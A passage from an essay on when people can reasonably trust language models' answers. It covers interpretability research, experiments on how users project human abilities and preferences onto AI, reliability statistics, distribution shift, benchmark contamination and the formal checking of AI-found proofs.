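A model's denial that something is happening inside it is weak evidence, and its reports depend partly on how it was trained and what it has just read. Noticing an artificial disturbance inside it is also much easier for a model than explaining why one diagnosis seemed better than another. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether models can be trained to describe their own workings accurately, because their ordinary explanations sometimes systematically miss what determined their decisions.

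### What inspection can establish

If Ann can't rely on a model's description of itself, researchers may be able to describe it for her. Until recently, many researchers thought that a network's individual units, called neurons, were a poor place to start. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an Anthropic study first published in 2024, found that neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The researchers trained a second network to re-express the model's activity as a larger set of "features", which were easier to interpret. Of the features they checked, 82 per cent had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron.

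Work in 2026 gives more support than earlier work to explaining models in terms of their neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When a model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons handled the step from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many learned features as "neurons in disguise", although it cites evidence that learned features are still easier to interpret than neurons on standard tests.

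With these methods, researchers can establish what many parts of a model respond to and, by changing those parts, whether a particular answer depends on them. That is enough to refute a false explanation, as in the addition case. Sometimes it also reveals a step Ann would recognise, such as going from a city to its state. Duede and Davey require this kind of transparency before a machine's reasoning can count as an extension of one's own. But researchers can know what each neuron does without knowing how well the neurons work together. Nikankin and colleagues could describe individual arithmetic neurons, but the neurons together did not form a method that anyone would teach.

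Different mechanisms can be equally reliable, so an unfamiliar mechanism is no evidence of unreliability. An ordinary computer chip adds in binary, which hardly anyone does, and it is better at adding than Ann. A defender of the function argument will therefore object that differences in inner workings shouldn't matter. But Ann still wouldn't know what to expect on questions outside the tests, where two mechanisms with equal test scores may perform very differently.

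The chip example suggests that understanding how something works is a better basis for Ann's trust than its likeness to her. Engineers understand the chip's adding circuit, so they can work out that it will correctly add any two whole numbers short enough for it to handle, including pairs nobody has ever entered. Ann has no comparable theory of Ben's mind, but she can rely on likeness because she knows from experience roughly where people go wrong. With a language model, she only partly understands how it works, and it is only partly like her. If inspection showed that a model adds by carrying, she could trust it with longer sums because carrying works for them, whether or not she adds that way herself.

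## Studies of how people extend trust to AI

Few people who use a language model have read a study of its errors or its neurons, so they decide when to rely on it mostly from the answers they have seen. Experiments suggest that they often interpret those answers as if a person had given them. These experiments can't justify people's trust, but they do show what happens when people assume that a machine's abilities are related to one another in the same way as their own.

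### Predicting one answer from another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people go from what they have seen a model get right or wrong to beliefs about where else it will succeed. They call this the "human generalization function". For example, someone who sees a language model invert a matrix correctly will probably expect it to manage simple arithmetic too, because people who can invert matrices can nearly always add.

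MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) describes a study in which participants saw a question that a person or a language model had answered correctly or incorrectly, then predicted whether the same person or model would get a related question right. The researchers collected about 19,000 predictions across 79 tasks and found that methods from natural language processing could forecast what people would infer. People therefore seem to generalise in a consistent way, even if they could not state the rule. Wrong answers changed people's beliefs about a model more than right ones did. People also tended to think that a model's performance on simple questions was a poor guide to its performance on complex ones.

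Participants were quite good at predicting other people's answers and much worse at predicting language models' answers. Ann's reasoning is therefore sensible when applied to Ben, since human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. It fails with models because a model's gaps need not resemble a person's, as Mancoridis and colleagues argued about exams.

Vafa and colleagues also found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 can do worse than simpler ones on the questions people choose to give them. In an invented example, Ann has 100 questions. She gains 1 point for a correct answer and loses 19 for a wrong one, so she should use a model only if it is more than 95 per cent likely to be right.

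- The weaker model can answer 60 of them. Ann has seen it make many mistakes, so she trusts it with only the 10 easiest. It gets them all right and she gains 10 points.
- The stronger model can answer 90. Ann has seen it solve hard problems, so she trusts it with all 100. She gains 90 points and loses 190.

If Ann lost only 1 point per mistake, she would earn 80 points with the stronger model and at most 60 with the weaker one. The stronger model does more harm at high stakes because its successes lead Ann to use it where she shouldn't. GPT-4 is now old and its successors make fewer mistakes, but the same can happen with any model that is less accurate than people expect on the questions they give it.

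### Why easy mistakes look so bad

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation, which they call human projection. It has two parts. First, people think of performance in a subject as depending on a single level of ability and on the difficulty of the question, much as the designers of standardised tests do. Second, they partly substitute human difficulty for the machine's:

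perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI,

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from 0 to 1.

Some mistakes seem to reveal much more about ability than others. Suppose a strong student fails 2 per cent of easy problems and 40 per cent of hard ones, while a weak student fails 20 and 80 per cent. The weak student is twice as likely as the strong one to fail a hard problem, but ten times as likely to fail an easy one, so a teacher who sees an easy mistake is right to think much less of the student. The same inference about a machine is unsound if different problems are easy for it.

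Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people expect AI to do worse on problems that humans find hard, using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used got 82 per cent right, against 67 per cent for people, and it failed about as often on problems people found easy as on those they found hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems. The effect was about half as strong as when they predicted a person's answers, so they didn't treat ChatGPT simply as another human. When they saw it fail, they lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for people.

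Projection can also make people trust a machine too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents mistakes made by Dewey, a mostly accurate chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a user asks which car seat to buy, answers about where to install the seat and about the best baby food are both useless, but the second seems much stranger. Of the participants who saw the more understandable kind of mistake, 49 per cent chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39 per cent of those who saw equally useless but stranger mistakes.

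A newer experiment did not find the same pattern in what people were willing to pay. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. For some participants it failed on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More mistakes led to lower bids, but bids averaged 23 cents after easy mistakes and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Easy mistakes did lower participants' expectations of AI's usefulness slightly more than hard ones did.

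The tool's failures followed a regular pattern, which may have made them easy to learn even though they were unlike a person's. Perhaps people object to strange mistakes mainly when they can't predict them. Anthis and colleagues suggest something similar, but they did not vary how easy the pattern was to learn.

### Expecting a machine to choose as one would oneself

The studies so far concern inferences from human abilities in general. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) found that people also project their own preferences onto a model. In the study, 300 Americans made nine economic choices, such as how much to gamble and how much to give to a stranger. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose, on average, on behalf of a user facing the same problems, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

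In one problem, participants chose how many of 100 tokens to give away. They gave 27 on average and predicted that GPT-4o would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Participants who gave more also predicted that GPT-4o would give more, by about 3.5 tokens on average for every 10 additional tokens they gave themselves.

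A second group of 300 predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own preferences only slightly more strongly than the first group did, but their predictions were more accurate. A person's own choice is some evidence of what other people will choose and much weaker evidence of what a model will choose, yet people seem to give it nearly the same weight in both cases.

The study is relevant to whether people should let a model act for them, but it doesn't measure trust in a model's judgment of facts, because these problems have no correct answers. A mathematical analysis by He and colleagues shows that a user who underestimates how much a model differs from people can be worse off when developers reduce the difference. Suppose Ann notices only half of the difference and lets the model choose for her whenever the difference seems smaller than 1. If the real difference is 2.1,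 she sees it as 1.05 and chooses for herself. If developers reduce it to 1.9, she sees it as 0.95 and lets the model choose, although she would still do better without it.

### What models know and what users think they know

Ann may also judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between users and a model. The calibration gap is the difference between users' confidence in the model's answers and the model's internal confidence. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well users' confidence and the model's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model's internal confidence averages 70 per cent but users think its answers are 85 per cent likely to be right. The calibration gap is then 15 percentage points. If users are equally confident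 in every answer while the model's confidence is higher for the correct ones, there is also a discrimination gap.

In experiments described by UC Irvine (2025), researchers gave 301 people 40 questions each, ranging from high-school to professional level, together with a model's answers. When they saw the model's ordinary explanations, people consistently overestimated how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

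One possible reason is that length is a better sign of knowledge in people than in language models. Someone who knows little about a subject usually runs out of things to say, while a language model can produce three paragraphs about anything. But the experiments did not compare models' explanations with people's, so they don't show that users were reasoning by analogy. Users might be impressed by long answers from anyone.

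Steyvers and colleagues narrowed both gaps by wording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, from "I am not sure" through "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". This helps only as far as the model's confidence is a good guide to whether its answers are right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models, like people, are overconfident on average. A user who adopted a model's confidence exactly would share its overconfidence.

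*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice suspend judgment less often, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy.

### From aversion and appreciation to context

Earlier studies of whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from other people seemed to reach opposite conclusions. As *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) summarises them, Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, which became known as algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, which is called algorithm appreciation. The two results are compatible, because seeing a mistake can put people off a source they would otherwise have favoured.

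Two large meta-analyses suggest that neither tendency is general. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect varied a lot between contexts, and they argue that the aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it. The other analysis, described by MIT Sloan, covered more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the decision doesn't need to take account of them as individuals. For example, people may prefer a machine's sales forecast to a person's.

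The first of these conditions is a belief about performance, which a person can hold without thinking that the machine is like them. So people don't seem to need similarity to rely on a machine, although they may use it to guess what the machine can do. These analyses mostly concern which source people prefer, and people can prefer the right source but still use it badly. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* cites a 2024 synthesis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people working with AI did not, on average, do better than whichever of the two was better alone.

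### Making a machine seem more human

If apparent likeness increases trust by itself, developers could make people trust a system more without making it more reliable. The largest test of this is *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most humanlike version of the chatbot had a human name, used emojis, varied its response speed and showed warmth. The least humanlike version had a robot icon and kept to the facts.

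People rated the first version as more humanlike, but not as more intelligent or competent. They also wrote more to it. In a game where they could entrust the chatbot with up to 100 points, they entrusted both versions with almost exactly the same amount. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions and Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them, but with about 100 people per version in each country, these differences are only suggestive. The game measures whether people expect the chatbot to treat them well, which is different from whether they would believe its answer to a medical question.

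A smaller study, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), did find an increase in trust. In it, 58 people talked to chatbots with different levels of warmth and competence. On seven-point scales, going from the coldest to the warmest chatbot raised ratings of similarity to the user by about 1 point and trust by 0.6. Going from the least to the most competent raised trust by 2.3 points. Warmth therefore seems to produce some trust that competence does not justify, but much less than competence produces. The researchers varied warmth and competence through instructions to the model and did not hold the accuracy of its answers fixed, so the warmer chatbots may also have given better or worse advice.

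The kind of likeness people see also matters. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans which mental states they thought ChatGPT could have, and gave them advice on which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent followed the advice more often. Those who thought it more conscious were more likely to say they trusted it in general, but they did not follow the advice more often.

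The advice actually came from earlier participants, whose answers were right 62 per cent of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. When the advice disagreed with them, people switched in 58 per cent of cases, and their accuracy hardly changed. This isn't evidence that they trusted the advice too much. When two equally accurate sources disagree on a question with two possible answers, each is right half the time, so switching makes no difference to accuracy on average.

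### Whether feedback corrects the mistake

Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment that combined humanlike presentation with a long run of feedback. Participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI system should attempt a mathematics problem, then learned whether their choice had succeeded. Half of the problems were easy for people and half were hard, and coloured labels marked which was which. From the success rates, one can work out how well each policy would do:

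| Policy | Easy for people | Hard for people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use a person | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| Always use the AI | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Use a person for easy problems and the AI for hard ones | 78% | 66% | 72% |

After 60 rounds, participants chose a final policy. Among those who had seen the AI with a name and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, 34 per cent chose to use it for everything and 55 per cent chose the best policy. Among those who had seen the same AI presented as a "black box" with no human features, the figures were 15 per cent and 73 per cent. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the result suggests that a humanlike appearance can do harm by affecting where people rely on a machine, even if it has little effect on their overall trust. Those who saw the AI do better than people on hard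 problems apparently inferred that it must do better on easy ones too.

Ordinary experience may correct this projection even less than the experiment did. He and colleagues found no good evidence that people who used AI more often projected their preferences less or predicted GPT-4o's choices better. In an older experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people still expected an AI system's different abilities to go together after seeing evidence that they did not. Everyday users rarely get 60 clearly marked results in a row, and developers may replace the model before users have learned its weaknesses, though Rambachan has suggested that people may improve just by using language models more.

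People respond to an AI's record when they can see it, though perhaps not by enough. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, participants bid an average of 27 cents for a chance at 50 cents after seeing the tool make one mistake in ten, and 21 cents after seeing it make five. If people bid exactly what the chance is worth, those bids imply success rates of 54 and 42 per cent, a much smaller drop than the fall in the tool's demonstrated success rate from 90 to 50 per cent. Some of the caution after only one mistake is reasonable, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and might have written them badly.

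Anthis and colleagues point out that people rely on calculators without hesitation because calculators behave as they expect. People don't assume that a calculator can write a letter just because it can multiply.

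## What track records can and cannot support

If a good track record is enough reason to trust a calculator, it may be enough for a language model too, and Ann could then ignore whether the model resembles her. But a language model answers many more kinds of question than a calculator, developers keep changing it, and nobody knows the right answer to some of the questions it answers.

### Relying on a machine without trusting it

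*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but can't properly trust them. A European Commission expert group had proposed trusting the technology itself, as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust. On the rational account, Ann trusts Ben if she predicts, usually from his past behaviour, that he will do what she is counting on. The affective account adds that she expects him to act out of goodwill towards her. On the normative account, she expects him to honour a commitment and can blame him if he doesn't. Ryan holds that only the rational account fits AI systems, because they feel nothing and can't be responsible for what they do, and that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

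Ryan, following Annette Baier, says that people we trust can betray us, while things we merely rely on can only disappoint us. One of Ryan's examples is an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict his behaviour, but he can't betray them, because they never trusted him.

*Trustworthy AI* objects that people ordinarily think they trust a new, well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old one, so a theory that says they are mistaken has to explain why. *Beyond the algorithm* summarises the view of Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp, who define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They think an AI system's function can give it obligations, so it could be trustworthy without goodwill. Ryan responds to such proposals that people can feel trust in a machine, but that the trust is misplaced.

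Who is right matters little for Ann's purposes, because Foley's argument concerns whether an opinion gives her a reason to believe something. She can have that reason without expecting goodwill, as when she reads Ben's private diary. Ryan's argument therefore doesn't show that Foley's kind of trust applies only to human beings. Ryan also has a practical reason for the distinction. If people held a self-driving car responsible for a crash, its manufacturer could escape responsibility.

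### Computational reliabilism

If Ann may only rely on a machine, she still needs to know when relying on it is reasonable. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) address this question for computer simulations. A large simulation involves more steps than any person could follow, so Ann could never believe its result if she had to check them all first. Their answer is computational reliabilism, the view that she is justified in believing the result if a reliable process produced it. This is related to the view Goldberg applied to testimony.

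Evidence of reliability then has to come from outside the computation. Durán and Formanek describe four sources of it, and a track record is only one. Verification and validation test whether the program does what its designers intended and whether its results match measurements. Robustness analysis tests whether the results hold when the model changes. The third source is the track record, meaning the history of successful and unsuccessful uses of the methods, and the fourth is the knowledge of the experts who build and run the simulation.

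*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the view to machine learning. It defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not yet come up. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but Durán also wants the system to draw on accepted scientific knowledge and its results to survive debate and testing by other researchers.

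Durán's main example is a network that two computer scientists trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. By Durán's account, it was right about 95 per cent of the time. Durán denies that this accuracy justifies believing someone is a criminal because the network classifies them as one, since the network has no connection with what researchers know about crime.

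That verdict seems right, but the example doesn't show that a good record is insufficient. The record covers one collection of photographs, in which the two groups might differ for reasons unrelated to crime, and Durán doubts that the accuracy would hold on a larger and more diverse set. If the network also classified 95 per cent of randomly chosen strangers correctly, it would be odd to call it unreliable, even if no one understood why it worked. Background knowledge matters here because it gives us reason to think the record probably won't extend to strangers.

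The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a single error can be serious enough that a system no longer counts as reliable, even though its error rate barely changes. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, illustrates this with the rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity was too large a number for the software to store. Durán replies that researchers should run the system again under similar conditions where possible. If the same error recurs, it is systematic, and they should check whether their evidence of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. If it doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck, and they can keep their assessment that the system is reliable.

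A fault is easier to diagnose if the error repeats, but an error that happens only once can still destroy a rocket. Humphreys' objection seems stronger as a point about when to act than about what to believe. Suppose a system saves Ann £1 each time she uses it, but one use in 10,000 produces an error that costs her £20,000. The system is right 99.99 per cent of the time, yet she loses about £1 per use on average. She can believe each answer and still refuse to act on it without contradicting herself.

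Ramón Alvarado has a different objection. He argues that rigorous science requires knowing how and why a system fails, and researchers usually can't trace a neural network's error to a particular step. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) responds by assessing the whole workflow instead of the network alone. One AI weather system typically produces 512 forecasts at a time, so a physically impossible forecast has little effect on the overall probabilities, as long as such forecasts are uncommon and don't all err in the same direction. Researchers have to know roughly when errors occur, and enough about the weather to discount them, but not what went wrong inside the network. The paper accepts that this approach may be impossible in subjects that people don't yet understand well.

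### How much a record supports

Suppose a machine answers 300 questions without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians usually rule out error rates that would make the observed run less than 5 per cent likely, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the machine's error rate is about 1 per cent. For runs without errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same result, so a bound of one error in 10,000 would take about 30,000 error-free trials. A single error among the 300 raises the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

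The calculation assumes that the questions are representative of those the machine will face in use, and that each is an independent trial. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) points out the first assumption, and also that demonstrating high reliability requires many samples. If the 300 questions are 30 questions each worded in ten ways, the run may amount to little more than 30 trials, which would put the bound nearer 10 per cent.

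Nothing in this calculation depends on who or what is answering. To include that, Ann can begin with an estimate and revise it as answers come in. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior treats her as though she had already seen *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones. After *r* more right answers and *w* more wrong ones, she should expect the next answer to be right with probability

(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *r* + *w*).

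Let her give Ben, a human stranger, a Beta(18, 2) prior, because she takes people to be right about such things nine times in ten. She gives an unfamiliar machine a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely. Her estimates then develop like this:

| Answers seen | Ben, starting from Beta(18, 2) | Machine, starting from Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 18 right out of 20 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
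| 180 right out of 200 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 right out of 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 right out of 200 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Similarity gives Ben a lead of 40 percentage points before either has answered anything. If both do well, the lead falls to 4 points after 20 answers and to less than half a point after 200. In the last two rows, Ben is no better than chance. Ann started with so much confidence in him that she still overestimates him badly after 20 answers, but she has nearly corrected this after 200. Similarity acts here as a starting estimate that a record gradually replaces.

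The formula is the same wherever Ann's prior for Ben comes from. If it comes from her experience of other people, it is itself a kind of record, which she extends to Ben because he is similar to them. But if it comes from her trust in herself, as Foley's argument suggests, she has no checked answers to support it.

Ann might try to use the record of similar machines to give this one a better prior. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that the record of deep learning in general is no use for judging a particular model, partly because nobody has access to the many failed attempts to train such models. A machine from a developer that has made several good products may warrant a better prior than Beta(1, 1), but Ann would need to know about the products the developer abandoned.

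A record also has to count the right thing. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not an overall error rate. At the start of November 2026, it was 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm had reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, and in November it reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

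The test also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. From the two figures we can estimate that, out of 100 questions, Carbon gets about 59 right and 5 wrong, while Opus gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Opus gets more right, but when it gives Ann an answer, that answer is wrong about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for Carbon. If she chose by the number of right answers alone, she would choose the model whose answers are more often wrong.

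### When a record stops applying

*Robustness quantification* (2025) observes that researchers often ignore distribution shift by tacitly assuming that a system's test cases match the cases it will meet in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) avoids this by defining a system's error rate relative to an operational profile, which states how likely each input is in actual use. In a simplified form,

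error rate in use = sum over kinds of case of (share of use × error rate on that kind).

Suppose a classifier gets 1 per cent of daylight pictures and 20 per cent of night pictures wrong. On a test with 95 per cent daylight pictures, its error rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20, or about 2 per cent. For someone who uses the same classifier on night pictures half the time, the error rate is 10.5 per cent. The test record is accurate, but only for the test's mix of pictures.

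Durán mentions face recognition systems that did well until people began wearing surgical masks. A less clear case is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had some success in the United States, although reporters later found many claims about it exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. The American results therefore could not settle how well the system would work elsewhere, although disagreeing with local doctors isn't the same as being wrong.

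Sometimes people cause the shift by acting on the machine's answers. Durán describes a network that predicted a low risk for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The prediction was statistically accurate, but it reflected the care these patients had been receiving. Doctors assumed that it compared patients who received the same care. If a hospital had sent asthma patients home because of their low risk, it would have removed the care that kept the risk low. A longer track record from the same hospital would not have exposed this problem.

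*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that robustness matters for knowledge, not just accuracy. It applies a safety condition to machine learning, under which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. A classifier that works only when nobody wears a mask may give Ann a true belief today, but a small change in circumstances would have given her a false one.

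Developers also change their systems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* with a net score of 44. By the start of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led, and Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from before and after the revision are not directly comparable. Suppose Ann has recorded 180 right answers out of 200 for a model that its developer has since replaced. She has to decide how much of that record to carry over. If she starts from Beta(1, 1) and counts ten old answers as one new one, her estimate of the new model's accuracy is 0.86 instead of 0.90. How heavily she should discount the old answers depends on how alike the two models are, and she can't learn that from the old record.

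A test also loses its value if the model has already seen the answers, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that exposure to past software flaws could affect the results of a hacking test, so the company also built new tests. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private and compares scores on the private and public sets. Across 86 models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. This is good evidence that the models had not gained much from seeing the public questions, though the comparison would not reveal an advantage that covered both sets equally.

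As models improve, existing tests stop distinguishing between them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, 99.9 per cent on a set of novel puzzles and 100 per cent on one hacking test. These results show that the model can do what the tests contain, but give little indication of where it starts to fail. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that AI capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. By then, public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. One person doing 300 different 27-hour tasks for comparison would need 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work. METR also found that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, so the record would be out of date long before that person finished.

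For some questions there is no track record, because nobody can say which answers were right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, stress that measures of past accuracy need known answers and are not available for the case at hand. If the answer were available, the machine's prediction would be unnecessary. Ann can score a forecast of tomorrow's weather by waiting a day, but she has no comparable way to score a forecast for 2060 or one of Gibbard's normative judgments. A machine's success on questions that people can score is some evidence about how well it answers the others, but how much depends on whether it uses the same abilities for both.

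### Whether a record needs similarity too

The track-record argument doesn't require minds to be alike, but it does require new cases to be like past ones. *From Hallucination to Reliability* makes this explicit for weather forecasting. Past success is a reason to expect future success only if the conditions are relevantly similar, and judging that requires knowing which conditions affect the forecasts. A critic of relying on track records alone can therefore argue that Ann still has to judge similarity, though between new questions and past ones rather than between the machine and herself.

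Random sampling solves part of this problem. Suppose a machine has sorted 300 documents for Ann, and she checks 30 of them at random without finding an error. By the earlier calculation, its error rate on the whole batch is probably below 10 per cent. Random selection meant she didn't have to judge whether the 30 resembled the rest. But the sample only covers documents she could have drawn, so for next month's batch she still has to assume that the documents and the machine will be much the same.

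Duede gives two reasons to think this assumption is especially risky for neural networks. In many subjects, rare and extreme cases are more common than in a normal distribution, and even a large test misses most of them. Several networks can also score equally well on a test but behave very differently in use. Duede concludes that a track record alone can't justify believing that a network is reliable, but that scientists can justify this belief in other ways, such as by experimenting on the network.

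The critic's best argument is that whether cases are similar depends on who or what is judging them. One classifier learned to tell huskies from wolves partly by whether there was snow in the picture. Ann sees a husky on snow as much like a husky on grass, but for the purpose of testing that classifier, it belongs with the wolves. If she tests the classifier only on huskies on grass, she will think its record covers all huskies, because they all seem alike to her. As with exams written for people, Ann can safely use her own sense of which questions go together to test Ben but not the machine, and a longer record of the same kind doesn't change that.

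However, Ann doesn't need the classifier to be like her if researchers can find out how it groups cases (for example, by changing the backgrounds of the pictures) and plan the tests accordingly. Relying on a track record therefore seems to require that future cases resemble past ones, and similarity between minds is a shortcut for judging whether they do.

A record also depends on whoever scores it. Suppose that the questions have yes-or-no answers and the scorer is right 90 per cent of the time. If a machine's accuracy is *a* and its mistakes are unrelated to the scorer's, its recorded score will be

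0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*).

If a scorer is right 90 per cent of the time, a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time would score only about 89 per cent, because the scorer would mark many of its right answers wrong. A machine that made exactly the same mistakes as the scorer would score 100 per cent, despite being right only 90 per cent of the time. Fallible scorers therefore favour machines that resemble them, even when the resemblance consists of shared errors.

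Anyone who compiles a record this way must trust their own faculties, which was Foley's starting point, but they don't need his principle about treating similar minds alike. When Ann notes that a forecast of rain was followed by rain, she trusts herself to recognise rain. She doesn't reason that the machine deserves some of the trust she gives herself, any more than she does when she tests a thermometer. Relying on a track record is therefore not just extending self-trust to machines, and Foley's egoist could accept every step.

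In practice, Ann rarely keeps the record herself. She reads scores published by other people, so she depends on their competence and honesty. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had raised some of the model's published scores after its launch and was still changing others. A company that corrects its figures may be more careful than one that never does, but anyone who had relied on the original scores had relied on a record that later changed. Duede quotes John Hardwig's view that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. For most users, the chain ends with testers they have never met. Foley's argument about strangers therefore still matters for trust in machines, because it bears on whether to believe the people who test them.

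### Checking the answer itself

Similarity and past accuracy both give Ann reasons to believe an answer based on its source. Sometimes she can instead check the answer itself.

Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture concerns maps that send each point to another point by polynomial formulas. It stated that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first, so the first never sends two different points to the same place.

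Baez (2026) gives the counterexample and invites people to check it. The map has determinant −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The third coordinate of the result is

2*x* − *x*³*z* − 3*x*²*y*.

For the second point this is 2 − 13/2 + 9/2, which is 0, as it should be. Ann can work out the other coordinates by hand. The determinant takes longer, but a computer algebra program can calculate it routinely. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Once Ann has checked the counterexample, the model's record and its similarity to her shouldn't affect whether she believes the result.

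The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and in September 2026 OpenAI proved that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof is far beyond what a person could check with a pencil. According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for some 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. OpenAI then ran the proof through Lean, a checking program of the kind that Duede and Davey describe, which Scientific American says "all but guarantees its correctness". Live Science also reports a dispute over whether OpenAI had used another team's ideas, but this affects who deserves credit, not whether the proof is sound.

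Someone who believes the theorem on this basis still has to trust that the part of Lean that accepts or rejects each step is sound, and that the computer ran it correctly. A second checker can reduce these doubts. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports a verification of Alpöge's map in a different system, Isabelle/HOL, on the same day that he announced the map and others posted checks in Lean. The same fault is unlikely to appear in both systems, though both checks assume that ordinary mathematics is consistent.

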